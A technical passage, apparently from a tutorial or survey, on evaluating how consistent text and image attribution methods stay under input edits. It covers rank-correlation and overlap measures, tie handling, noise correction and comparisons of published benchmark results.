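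Similar disagreements occurred earlier in work on images, where attributions score pixels instead of words. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured stability by Spearman's rho and by the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels. Adding random noise too faint to notice left, on average, less than 30% of those pixels in the top 1,000, though the overall shape of the attribution maps changed little. They also measured how far the centre of the map moved, which matched the visible change better than either of the other measures.

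Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that top-k overlap penalizes tiny shifts in position. They proposed a version that counts a top pixel as matched if it lies within a few pixels of a top pixel in the other map. The next table shows their results for ImageNet photographs with random noise added. Adversarial training means training a model on images altered to fool it.

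| Saliency method | Training | Top-k overlap | Overlap within 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Simple gradient | Adversarial | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | Ordinary | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | Adversarial | 0.19 | 0.73 |

Adversarial training appears to reduce the stability of integrated gradients by the strict measure and to improve it slightly by the lenient one. Kamath and colleagues also selected top pixels that were spread across the image. On ordinary models, the simple gradient then fell from first to fourth among six saliency methods.

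The lenient scores are hard to interpret without a chance level. A window of three pixels in every direction covers 49 pixels, so the windows around 1,000 scattered pixels could cover most of a typical 50,000-pixel image, and almost any pixel would then count as a match.

Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people, and report that 70% of the responses agreed with the lenient measure and 30% with top-k overlap. But they counted a response in favour of top-k overlap only if the person preferred the original map to the perturbed one. They counted it in favour of the lenient measure if the person saw no difference, found both maps relevant to the image despite their differences, or preferred the perturbed map, so even random answers could favour the lenient measure.

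### Matching the measure to the question

Whether a measure is too strict or too lenient depends on what it is used for, so an evaluator should decide what has to stay the same before looking at any results. If users see three highlighted words, top-3 overlap directly measures whether those words change, while a correlation over 150 words doesn't. If the attribution scores feed into another calculation, their sizes matter, so comparing ranks alone isn't enough.

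If the scores are non-negative and each list sums to 1, the share of importance that moved from some words to others is half the sum of the absolute differences between each word's two scores. In the example, the differences sum to 0.46, so 23% of the total importance moved. Neither Pearson correlation nor cosine similarity measures this share.

That sum, known as the ℓ1 distance, can't replace a rank measure. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) finds that attributions at the same ℓ1 distance can have very different Kendall correlations. For instance, if the perturbed scores had been 0.73 for "dull", 0.14 for "mess", 0.07 for "movie", 0.03 for "is", 0.02 for "the" and 0.01 for "a", the distance would still be 0.46, but the order would be unchanged, so tau would be 1.

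*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticizes current robustness tests for largely ignoring differences in the model's output. Switching to a different rank correlation or overlap measure wouldn't fix that.

It is usually worth reporting one measure that focuses on the top words and one that uses the scores themselves, because a large gap between them shows where the attributions differ. The table lists the main options.

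| Question | Measure | Score for the example | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the most important word the same? | Top-1 overlap | 0 | Two nearly equal top words can easily swap |
| Are the k words that users see the same? | Top-k overlap | 1 at k = 2 | Ignores the order within the top k |
| Is the order similar, especially near the top? | Extrapolated RBO | 0.88 at p = 0.9, 0.48 at p = 0.5 | Depends heavily on p, and short lists have a high chance level |
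| Do the lists share their top words at every depth? | MAP | 0.79 | The chance level is 0.58 for six words, and top changes count for little in long inputs |
| Is the full order the same? | Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho | 0.73 or 0.89 | Unimportant words dominate in long inputs |
| Are the scores in similar proportions? | Pearson correlation | 0.82 | One very high score can hide every other change |
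| How much importance moved between words? | Half the ℓ1 distance | 0.23 | Doesn't show whether the order changed |

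## Handling ties and near-ties

In the running example, no two words in the same input have the same score, so sorting them gives only one order. Many real attributions contain ties, and the order of the tied words then depends on the sorting program rather than the saliency method.

### Where ties come from

Sparse saliency methods produce the largest ties because they score only a few words and leave the rest at zero. In a 150-word review with ten scored words, the other 140 tie for last place.

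LIME attributions can also be sparse. Wang and colleagues set a parameter K to 10 in their LIME experiments. In the original LIME algorithm, K is the maximum number of words in the explanation, but they describe it as the number of tokens in each altered copy of the input. If K had its usual meaning, at most ten words per input received a score. Their rationales for textual similarity cover about half of the input, so the rationale for any text much longer than 20 words would have to include unscored words.

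LIME also gives every occurrence of a repeated word the same score, so the occurrences stay tied even if the evaluator numbers them. With LIME, it is therefore simpler to keep one entry per distinct word in both lists.

Rounding also creates ties. If the scores of 150 words add up to 1, the average is about 0.007, so rounding to two decimals leaves many words at 0.00 or 0.01. The evaluator should compare the unrounded scores.

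Coarse scales also produce ties. If a language model rates the importance of each word from 1 to 5, a 20-word input has at least 30 tied pairs out of 190, and probably many more. *Ties Matter* reports that when researchers prompted GPT-4 to rate translations, between 47% and 70% of pairs were tied, depending on the languages. For two models trained to output a continuous quality score, at most 1.3% were tied. Ratings of single words may behave differently, but it is worth checking for ties when the ratings come from a prompted model.

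### One attribution with several scores

Suppose a sparse method scores "dull" 0.6 and "mess" 0.4 in both "the film is a dull mess" and "the movie is a dull mess", and gives the other four words zero. The two attributions are identical when "film" is matched to "movie", but most measures based on order still depend on how the program sorts the zeros.

| Measure | Zeros in the same order | Zeros in random orders (average) | Zeros in opposite orders |
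|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| MAP | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Spearman's rho | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The order of tied words doesn't affect Pearson correlation, which doesn't use ranks, or top-2 overlap, which compares only the two words ranked above the ties. Kendall's tau falls furthest because six of the 15 word pairs consist of two words with zero attribution.

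The order of tied words affects MAP more in long inputs. If ten of 150 words have nonzero scores and keep their order after the perturbation, the other 140 are tied at zero. MAP is 1.00 if those 140 are in the same order in both rankings, 0.66 on average if their orders are random, and 0.51 if their orders are opposite. Two unrelated rankings would also score about 0.51.

### Sorting tied words by position

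Wang and colleagues don't say how they break ties, either in their definition of MAP or in their description of the implementation. Their formula requires a list of the top i words, which isn't unique when depth i falls inside a block of tied words. Their sorting function probably determined the order of tied words. Python's built-in sort, for example, keeps tied items in their input order, which for a sentence is usually the order of the text.

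A synonym swap keeps the text order, so if ties are broken by position, words tied at zero are sorted the same way before and after the swap. This can make a useless attribution look perfect. If a method gives every word the same score, both sorted lists follow the order of the sentence, and MAP is 1. With random tie-breaking, MAP would average 0.58, the chance level for six words.

Corsi describes the same inflation in comparisons of search engines, where programs often break ties by document number. On real search results, breaking ties by document number instead of at random changed RBO enough to show in the two decimals usually reported in 10% of cases.

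A syntax change has the opposite effect. Suppose the perturbed input is "a dull mess is the film", and every word keeps its score. The words with zero scores now appear in the order "a", "is", "the", "film" instead of "the", "film", "is", "a". MAP is 0.83, the lowest possible value for these two attributions. Sorting ties by position therefore makes the sparse method look perfectly stable under synonym swaps and less stable under syntax changes, although its scores are the same in both tests.

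Syntax changes also had the lowest MAP in many of Shen and colleagues' results. But the results discussed earlier used attention weights, which are rarely exactly equal, so tie-breaking is unlikely to explain them. No published work seems to have measured how much ties affect the consistency scores of attributions.

Breaking ties once at random isn't a good solution because it adds noise. McSherry and Najork (2008), in *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores*, found that different valid orders of the same tied search results could change the ranking of the scoring functions they were comparing.

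### Average ranks and Kendall's tau-b

For Spearman's rho, the usual remedy is to give each tied word the average of the ranks that its block occupies:

rank = (t + b)/2

Each token in a tied block gets rank (t + b)/2, where t is the top rank of the block and b is the bottom rank. The four zeros occupy ranks 3 to 6, so each gets rank 4.5. The evaluator then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks, which is 1 in this case. The shortcut formula based on Σd² is not exact when there are ties.

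Kendall's tau has two common versions. The formula given earlier is τ_a, and τ_b has a different denominator:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_o)·(C + D + T_p))

C is again the number of word pairs that keep their order, and D is the number that reverse it. T_o is the number of pairs tied only in the original input, and T_p is the number tied only in the perturbed input.

In the sparse example, nine pairs keep their order, none reverse it, and six are tied in both lists. So τ_a is 9/15 = 0.6, and τ_b is 9/√(9 × 9) = 1. τ_a matches the table because it is the average tau over all possible orders of the tied words. τ_b leaves out pairs that are tied in both lists.

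Pairs tied in only one list still lower τ_b. If the edit gave the four zeros distinct small scores, and "dull" and "mess" kept their top two ranks, τ_b would be 9/√(15 × 9) = 0.77.

Kendall's *The treatment of ties in ranking problems* (1945) compared two earlier corrections for rank correlation and set out when each is better. Corsi explains the later distinction between the two versions of tau, in which τ_a suits comparison with a reference ranking and τ_b suits comparison when neither ranking is the reference. τ_b therefore suits a consistency test, since nobody knows that the original attribution is correct.

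Evaluators should state which version of Kendall's tau they used. *Ties Matter* reports that, between 2010 and 2022, an annual competition for measures of translation quality used four versions that differed mainly in how they treated ties.

### Averaging the overlap over all orders

The evaluator can average MAP over every possible order of the tied words without listing the orders. Corsi derives the formula for this average for RBO, but the formula also applies to MAP because both measures use the same overlap at each depth.

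Suppose a tied block occupies ranks t to b. At depth i, each word in the block gets a weight c, the share of possible orders in which it is among the top i:

- c = 0 if i is less than t
- c = 1 if i is at least b
- c = (i − t + 1)/(b − t + 1) otherwise

A word without ties is a block of one. The average overlap at depth i is then

A_i = (1/i) · Σ c_o·c_p

where c_o and c_p are a word's weights in the original and perturbed lists, and the sum runs over all words.

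In the sparse example at depth 3, "dull" and "mess" have a weight of 1 in both lists. Each of the four zeros has a weight of 1/4 in both, so it adds 1/16 to the sum. The overlap is (2 + 4/16)/3 = 0.75. The overlaps at depths 1 to 6 are 1, 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.85 and 1, which average to the 0.89 in the table.

McSherry and Najork give a simpler formula that works for top-k overlap when only the perturbed list has ties:

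overlap = (1/k) · (R + (k − u)·r/m)

The tied block that crosses the cut-off has m words, r of which are in the original's top k. Another u words rank above the block, and R of those are in the original's top k. The top-k overlap is then (R + (k − u) × r/m)/k. For example, if the original ranks "dull", "mess" and "film" highest and the perturbed attribution is the sparse one, the top-3 overlap is (2 + 1 × 1/4)/3 = 0.75. Their formula for average precision applies to the retrieval measure, so it can't replace Corsi's method here.

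Averaging has one drawback, which is that a sparse attribution scores less than 1 even when compared with itself. Corsi therefore also gives a corrected version:

A_i = Σ c_o·c_p / √(Σ c_o² · Σ c_p²)

Identical attributions now score 1 at every depth. But so do two completely flat attributions, so the evaluator should still count these separately.

### Reporting the lowest and highest score

Another option is to report the range of scores that the ties allow. *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) gives procedures for finding the lowest and highest scores. To find the lowest score, the program delays the overlap by placing each tied item as deep as possible in one list and as early as possible in the other. To find the highest, it goes down the lists one rank at a time and chooses items that match as early as possible.

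In tests on artificial rankings of 10 to 100 items, the average gap between the lowest and highest RBO was 0.27 at p = 0.9 when more than 60% of the items were tied. Sparse attributions can easily have that many ties, but the ties are usually at the bottom of the list, where RBO gives them less weight.

For the six-word example, MAP ranges from 0.83 to 1.00. Over a test set, the evaluator can average the lowest scores and the highest scores separately. If one saliency method's lowest average is above another's highest, the choice of tie rule can't change which looks more stable. Tsatsanis (2025) studies the same kind of uncertainty for Kendall's tau in *Quantifying Uncertainty due to Ties in Rank Correlation Coefficients*. In the six-word example, tau ranges from 0.20 to 1.00.

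Corsi and Urbano warn that a range of RBO scores is hard to interpret because RBO has no known reference value, such as 0 for a correlation. For complete lists of the same words, the chance levels given earlier serve as that reference.

### When shared zeros count as agreement

Sparse attributions pose some problems that careful treatment of ties doesn't solve. Suppose all the importance in a 20-word input is on one word. After the edit, it could all stay on that word or all move to another. Any useful measure should clearly separate these two cases.

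| Measure | Importance stays | Importance moves |
|---|---|---|
| MAP, ties in text order | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| MAP, tied words share the top rank of their block | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| MAP, averaged over all orders | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| MAP, Corsi's corrected version | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| MAP, lowest to highest | 0.48 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.95 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | −0.05 |
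| Top-1 overlap | 1.00 | 0.00 |

(The first row assumes that the two words are the last two in the sentence. Other positions give between 0.82 and 0.95.)

The second row gives the worst result in the table, even though it follows Corsi's recommendation for ties that represent true equality, as the zeros of a sparse method seem to. The 18 words that score zero both times count as agreement, and they outweigh the only two words that ever get a nonzero score. Averaging over all orders avoids inflating the second case, but the first case then scores only 0.64. The ranges don't separate the cases either, because they overlap too much.

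The best remedy for MAP is to cut both lists before the tied block. The evaluator counts the nonzero words in each list and uses the smaller count as k. In the table, k is 1, so MAP equals top-1 overlap. In the six-word example, k is 2 and MAP is 1. The chance level then varies with k across pairs, so the evaluator should rescale each score before averaging.

The evaluator should also report how many words have nonzero scores before and after the edit. If that number rises from two to nine, the attribution has changed considerably, but cutting both lists after two words hides the change. With signed scores, the zeros lie in the middle of the ranking, above the words that oppose the prediction. Cutting the list before the zeros also removes the opposing words, so they need a separate comparison from the bottom of the list.

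Pairwise accuracy, the measure that *Ties Matter* proposes, is the share of word pairs that have the same order in both lists or are tied in both:

accuracy = (C + T_op) / (n(n − 1)/2)

T_op is the number of pairs tied in both lists. The paper illustrates it with the human scores 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. One automatic scorer swaps the top two items and keeps the zeros tied. Another keeps the top two in order but gives the other four different scores.

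| Measure | Top two swapped, zeros still tied | Top two in order, zeros separated |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.93 | 0.60 |

In the paper, the first scorer is considered better because it gets only one pair wrong, while the second gets six wrong. This makes sense for judging translations, since two flawless translations are equally good. It is less convincing for attributions, because the first change puts a different word on top, while the second may only add tiny scores to words nobody would look at.

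Ties can also remove difficult cases from an average. *Ties Matter* sorted the continuous scores of an automatic translation measure into a few equal-width groups. In some sets of translations, all the scores became equal and τ_b became undefined. The remaining sets had a much higher average correlation, although the coarser scores contained less information. A saliency method with a coarse scale could look more consistent for the same reason.

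### Near-ties

In the running example, "the" scores 0.04 and "is" scores 0.03 after the edit. The corrections for ties don't apply because the scores differ, but the order of the two tokens means little if scores vary by about 0.01 between runs of the method. Jukić and colleagues objected to rank correlations partly because of such small differences.

Corsi counts items as tied when the observations are too noisy to show their true order. An evaluator can do the same by estimating the noise and treating scores that differ by less than that amount as tied.

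To estimate the noise, the evaluator runs the saliency method several times on the same unedited input. Let s be the standard deviation of a word's score over these runs. If two words have the same true score and their noise is independent and roughly normal, the difference between their measured scores will exceed

δ = 1.96 · √2 · s ≈ 2.8·s

only about one time in 20. Scores that must add up to 1 aren't independent, so with enough runs it is better to calculate the standard deviation of the difference directly.

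Suppose s is 0.01 for every word in the running example, which makes δ about 0.028. In the original, only "the" (0.02) and "a" (0.01) become tied. In the perturbed input, "the", "is" and "a" all do. Eleven word pairs then keep their order, one reverses it, one is tied in both lists and two are tied only in the perturbed list:

τ_b = (11 − 1) / √(12 × 14) = 0.77

Tau was 0.73 before merging. After merging, the reversal of "is" and "the" no longer counts, but the reversal of "dull" and "mess" still does because their scores differ by much more than the noise. MAP, averaged over all orders of the tied words, changes only from 0.79 to 0.78 because the swap near the bottom of the ranking had little effect on it.

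Merging near-ties is harder when many scores are close together. If the threshold δ is 0.028, adjacent scores in the list 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 are close enough to merge, but the first and last are 0.04 apart. Merging in a chain could therefore turn a long tail of gradually falling scores into one huge tie. For Kendall's tau, the evaluator can apply δ to each pair of words separately. MAP requires blocks of tied words, so the evaluator can go down the list and start a new block whenever a score is more than δ below the highest score in the current block.

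Some saliency methods return the same scores on every run, so their estimated noise is zero, but tiny differences between their scores may still be unimportant. For integrated gradients, the evaluator could instead vary the number of steps along the path (Wang and colleagues used 300) and measure how much the scores change.

The evaluator should set δ from unedited inputs before computing any consistency scores. A larger δ merges more words, and if it merges all of them, Corsi's corrected version of the overlap gives a perfect score. *Ties Matter* also adds ties, choosing them to maximize agreement with human scores, which is reasonable when those scores are an independent standard. In a consistency test, both lists come from the saliency method under test, so choosing δ to maximize agreement would hide disagreement. Reporting the result both with and without merging is safer.

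## Allowing for the saliency method

A consistency score depends heavily on the saliency method, even when the evaluator has aligned the words and dealt with ties. Wang and colleagues measured a MAP of 75.9 with attention weights and 40.6 with integrated gradients, using the same English film reviews and the same RoBERTa-large model. A low score may come from the saliency method, the model, the edit or some combination.

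### Three gradient methods on three networks

Ding and Koehn trained three kinds of language model on the same Wikipedia text: a transformer, an LSTM and a QRNN. The last two are recurrent networks, which carry a memory from word to word. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between the scores before and after the nouns changed. The Syneval column covers correct verb forms, and the other two cover the pronoun tags in Winobias.

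| Network | Saliency method | Syneval | Winobias, feminine | Winobias, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Plain gradient | 0.532 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 0.481 | 0.560 | 0.404 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.795 |
| QRNN | Plain gradient | 0.226 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 0.166 | 0.184 | 0.239 |
| QRNN | Integrated gradients | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.622 |
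| Transformer | Plain gradient | 0.367 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 0.604 | 0.775 | 0.752 |
| Transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.521 | 0.542 | 0.494 |

SmoothGrad is the most consistent method on the transformer but the least consistent on the QRNN, so someone who tested only the transformer would recommend the wrong method for the QRNN. Integrated gradients has the best result in every column for the LSTM, but on the transformer it is no better than the plain gradient for pronouns.

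Small gaps in the Syneval column mean little because the pairs come from only 24 templates. If the correlation varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of about 0.06, which is larger than the gap between 0.532 and 0.481. With Winobias's 254 templates, the standard error would be about 0.02.

The plain gradient has the same average Pearson correlation for both pronouns, to three decimals, in all three networks. Ding and Koehn write that they always explain the tag the model prefers, but the two columns would then cover different sentences and would be very unlikely to match. They probably explained both tags for every sentence. With only two tags, whatever raises the probability of one lowers that of the other, so the two gradients have opposite signs. Reversing the signs in both lists of attributions doesn't change the Pearson correlation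 between them.

If that is right, SmoothGrad's drop from 0.560 to 0.404 on the LSTM comes mostly from the choice of tag, since the sentences and the network are the same. Evaluators should therefore explain the same output before and after the edit, and state which output they chose.

A small change to the network can also change the result. Ding and Koehn trained smaller networks to imitate the originals. Using three layers instead of four in the QRNN raised the score for integrated gradients from 0.499 to 0.891 on the feminine cases and from 0.448 to 0.733 on Syneval. Reducing the transformer from 16 layers to four raised the score for SmoothGrad from 0.775 to 0.932 on the feminine cases but lowered it from 0.604 to 0.569 on Syneval.

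### Attention, LIME and integrated gradients

Wang and colleagues compared a different set of methods. These are their English MAP scores:

| Model | Saliency method | Sentiment | Textual similarity | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Attention | 67.8 | 76.0 | 88.3 |
| LSTM | LIME | 63.2 | 60.0 | – |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 67.2 | 69.0 | 72.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | Attention | 69.2 | 73.6 | 55.0 |
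| RoBERTa-base | LIME | 61.0 | 70.5 | – |
| RoBERTa-base | Integrated gradients | 64.1 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | Attention | 75.9 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | LIME | 62.9 | 71.8 | – |
| RoBERTa-large | Integrated gradients | 40.6 | 49.7 | 18.0 |

(They left LIME out of reading comprehension because its design is for classification. The 18.0 may be a misprint, as discussed earlier.)

On sentiment, the three methods differ by at most 5 points on the LSTM and by up to 35 points on RoBERTa-large. The test has 1,999 pairs, so if the standard deviation across pairs is 25 points, each average has a standard error of about 0.6. The difference between 67.8 and 67.2 on the LSTM could easily be due to chance, but the differences on RoBERTa-large are far too big to be.

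Attention has the highest MAP in eight of the nine English combinations of model and task, but in only four of the nine Chinese ones. In Chinese reading comprehension, integrated gradients scores higher than attention on all three models (61.9 against 48.8 on RoBERTa-large, for instance). In Chinese textual similarity, LIME scores higher than attention on both RoBERTa models. The general claim that attention is the most consistent method is therefore too strong, even for this benchmark.

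"Attention" also means different things in different rows. For sentiment with RoBERTa, the score is the weight the start marker gives each word in the last layer, averaged over the layer's heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights. In reading comprehension, it is the average weight a passage word gives to the question's words.

The sentiment LSTM does not use attention to make its prediction. It passes its last hidden state through one more layer and then classifies the text. Wang and colleagues take the dot product of that layer's output with each word's hidden state, divide by the sum over all words, and call the result an attention weight. This weight measures similarity between two representations, so its consistency is weak evidence about attention in a transformer.

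### Larger models and integrated gradients

Shen and colleagues compared attention with integrated gradients on models that fill in a masked word. They included ERNIE, a family of language models from Baidu. These are the results on the grammar sets:

| Language | Model | Attention, MAP | Attention, Pearson | Integrated gradients, MAP | Integrated gradients, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | BERT-base | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
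| Chinese | RoBERTa-base | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Chinese | ERNIE-base | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Chinese | ERNIE-large | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| English | BERT-base | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| English | BERT-large | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| English | RoBERTa-base | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| English | RoBERTa-large | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

(The Pearson values cover only the pairs that passed the significance filter, so they are probably too high.)

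Attention scores highest in every row, and the gap is widest on the large models. The two Baidu papers together allow 21 comparisons between a base model and the large model of the same family on the same test set. The MAP of integrated gradients is lower on the large model in 20 of them. The exception is RoBERTa on English factual knowledge, where MAP rises from 0.41 to 0.45. Attention's MAP falls in 12 of the 21, rises in five and stays the same in four.

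This is the clearest pattern in the three benchmarks, but it doesn't prove that integrated gradients gets worse as models grow. Ding and Koehn trained small transformer language models with two, four and eight layers from scratch, with a grammatical tag as the output, and integrated gradients was generally more consistent on the deeper ones. The base and large models in the Baidu papers have 12 and 24 layers, and differ from these models in training and task. A large model also differs from its base version in width and number of heads as well as depth, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

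### Differences between kinds of edit

Syntax changes usually lower consistency more than word changes do. The Chinese results given earlier for grammar, word meaning and factual knowledge fit this, and so do the remaining two Chinese sets: MAP falls from 0.809 for dispensable words to 0.663 for syntax on reasoning, and from 0.912 to 0.833 on computation. The English results are less uniform:

| English test set | Dispensable words | Important words | Syntax |
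|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.913 | 0.821 | 0.837 |
| Word meaning | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.644 |
| Factual knowledge | 0.783 | 0.750 | 0.512 |
| Reasoning | 0.874 | 0.821 | 0.753 |
| Computation | 0.921 | 0.877 | 0.888 |

On grammar and computation, changes to important words have a slightly larger effect than changes to syntax.

Shen and colleagues give this breakdown only for RoBERTa-base with attention. It would be useful to know whether syntax changes hurt integrated gradients more, and MAP*, the version without syntax changes, gives a rough idea. On English factual knowledge with RoBERTa-base, attention rises from 0.63 to 0.85 when the syntax pairs are gone, and integrated gradients rises from 0.41 to 0.67. The gains are similar, so syntax changes are unlikely to be the main reason that integrated gradients trails attention. (MAP* probably leaves out other pairs too, so the estimate is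 loose.)

Comparing saliency methods is fair only if every method runs on the same pairs. The evaluator can then subtract one method's score from another's for each pair and average the differences, which removes the variation caused by some edits being harsher than others.

### What might cause the differences

None of the three benchmarks changes one factor at a time to isolate a cause. The SmoothGrad results come closest to testing one, and most of the other explanations are conjectures.

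The idea that inconsistency comes mainly from sharp changes in the gradient between nearby points has some support for the transformer but fails as a general explanation. If it were true in general, averaging over 30 noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, should help on every network. SmoothGrad raises the correlation for feminine pronouns from 0.545 to 0.775 on the transformer, but on the QRNN it lowers the correlation from 0.566 to 0.184.

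SmoothGrad adds randomness of its own, which may explain part of its failure on the QRNN. Averaging 30 copies reduces the random part of a score to 1/√30, or 18%, of its size in a single copy, which is still a lot if the added noise changes the gradient drastically. Ding and Koehn set the amount of noise in proportion to the norm of the model's embedding matrix, so the amount differs between networks and may have been too large for the QRNN. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying the amount on the QRNN.

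Both Baidu papers average attention over all heads in the last layer. If an edit shifts each head's weight on a word by an independent random amount, the average over 12 heads shifts 29% as much as a single head. But when the heads focus on different words, averaging also reduces the differences between the words' weights, so it may not improve the ranking. Comparing the consistency of single heads with that of their average would be an easy test.

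Attention may follow a fixed pattern. A head that always attends most to full stops, or to the word next to the masked one, will give consistent attributions under almost any edit. To check for this, the evaluator can compare attributions between sentences that have the same structure but different answers. If the attention attributions agree nearly as well between these sentences as they do before and after harmless edits, their high score comes mostly from the structure.

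For a given input, the last-layer attention weights are the same whether the evaluator wants to explain "positive" or "negative", but integrated gradients must be computed for one particular output. If an edit changes the predicted word and the evaluator explains the new prediction, integrated gradients explains a different output before and after the edit. This may matter for the masked-word tests, where RoBERTa-base's first guess was right for only 2.9% of the English factual knowledge inputs, though a wrong guess can also stay the same after an edit. Restricting the comparison to pairs with the same prediction would show whether it does.

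Shen and colleagues offer a different explanation, that interactions between words matter more when a model predicts a word from context. That might make attention a better explanation of the prediction, but it isn't obvious why it would make attention more stable.

Implementations of integrated gradients approximate the integral by adding up gradients at a limited number of points between the baseline and the input. If the prediction jumps between two of these points, the sum can miss part of the change.

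Suppose the model's output is the sum of two parts, one driven by "dull" and the other by "mess", and each part rises from 0 to 0.5 along the path. The rise for "dull" is centred halfway along and the rise for "mess" at 55%, and 90% of each rise takes place within 6% of the path. Both words deserve a score of 0.5. (The calculation below uses logistic curves and evenly spaced points that include the end of the path.)

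| Number of steps | Score of "dull" | Score of "mess" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.07 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With ten steps, one point falls exactly on the jump for "dull", and the jump for "mess" falls between two points. An edit that moved the two jumps in opposite directions, each by 5% of the path, could reverse the two scores, even though each word would still contribute 0.5.

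The evaluator can check for this error by adding up the scores. Exact integrated gradients scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, which is 1.00 here. If the computed scores have a different sum, the evaluator should use more steps. A correct sum suggests but doesn't prove that the scores are accurate, because errors in different words' scores can cancel.

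Ding and Koehn computed integrated gradients with 100 steps, as did Shen and colleagues, while Wang and colleagues used 300. The method did badly on large models at both settings, so having too few steps probably doesn't fully explain the poor results. Large models could still need more than 300 steps if their outputs change more abruptly along the path.

The two Baidu papers used different baselines, padding tokens in one and all-zero embeddings in the other, and both found lower consistency on large models. This makes it less likely that either baseline alone explains the result. But both baselines are unlike any text the models saw in training, and large models may behave especially erratically along the path from such a baseline to the input, though this is a conjecture.

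**Random sampling in LIME.** LIME alters its copies of the input at random, so two runs on the same text give slightly different scores. If each copy keeps each word with a probability of one half, and the copies have equal weight in the fit, the standard deviation of a word's score is roughly

s ≈ 2σ/√N

where N is the number of copies and σ is the typical error of the linear fit. With σ = 0.2, s is about 0.006 for the 5,000 copies that Wang and colleagues used, and 0.04 for 100 copies.

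In the running example, the scores of "is" and "the" are 0.03 apart in the original. With 100 copies, LIME would put them in the wrong order in about 30% of runs, and with 5,000 copies it almost never would. "Dull" would stay ahead of "mess" with either number. Sampling noise therefore probably causes little of LIME's inconsistency in this benchmark, at least for words with clearly different scores. In long texts, many words have almost the same score, and even noise of s = 0.006 can reorder them.

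### Separating method noise from the effect of the edit

Rerunning the saliency method on an unchanged input shows how much noise alone lowers the consistency score. The evaluator compares the two runs with the same measure used to compare the original and edited inputs. If attributions from two runs on "the film is a dull mess" correlate at 0.82 on average, then a correlation of 0.82 with the attributions for "the movie is a dull mess" is no evidence that the edit had any effect.

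For Pearson correlation, there is a standard correction for noise. Suppose each run gives a fixed score plus independent random noise. Then

r_edit = r_true · √(r_o · r_p)

- r_edit is the correlation between the original and perturbed scores, with one run of each.
- r_o is the correlation between two runs on the original input.
- r_p is the correlation between two runs on the perturbed input.
- r_true is the correlation that the evaluator would get without noise.

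The formula holds because independent noise leaves the covariance between the two inputs unchanged on average but increases the variance of each list.

For the running example, r_edit is 0.82. If r_o were 0.95 and r_p were 0.90, r_true would be 0.82/√(0.95 × 0.90) = 0.89. Noise would then account for a little over a third of the gap between r_edit and perfect agreement. The correction becomes unreliable when the rerun correlations are low, and for a single short pair it can produce a value above 1. The correction is more reliable with correlations averaged over the test set.

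MAP has no equally simple correction, but the rerun score can serve as a practical ceiling. Suppose two runs on the same six-word input have an average MAP of 0.90, or 0.76 after rescaling for chance. The example's rescaled MAP of 0.50 is then about two thirds of that ceiling.

The evaluator can also reduce the noise by averaging several runs for each input before comparing anything. If single runs correlate at r, averages of k runs correlate at

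k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.6, averaging five runs raises the correlation to 0.88 and averaging ten raises it to 0.94. But averaging changes what is measured. A user who sees a single LIME run gets the noise too, so the single-run score describes that user's situation better.

Programs often fix the random seed, the number that determines all their "random" choices, so that results are repeatable. Two runs with the same seed agree perfectly, which makes the saliency method appear to have no noise. To measure the noise, the evaluator has to change the seed between reruns.

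A fixed seed can also raise the agreement between an original and its edited version. If the two inputs have the same length, LIME may remove words from the same positions in both, so their scores share much of the same random error. Sharing a seed is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a synonym swap, but the advantage mostly disappears when an edit adds a word and shifts the positions. A test that includes both kinds of edit should use different seeds throughout, or insertions may look more harmful than they are.

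Attention weights, the plain gradient and integrated gradients involve no randomness, so they normally give the same scores on every run. If the scores differ, someone has usually forgotten to disable dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network.

Attribution scores that repeat perfectly can still depend on arbitrary choices. For integrated gradients, the evaluator can vary the baseline and the number of steps on an unedited input. If changing the baseline moves the scores as much as a synonym swap does, a low consistency score isn't good evidence about the model. The correction formula doesn't apply here because the difference between two baselines is systematic rather than random.

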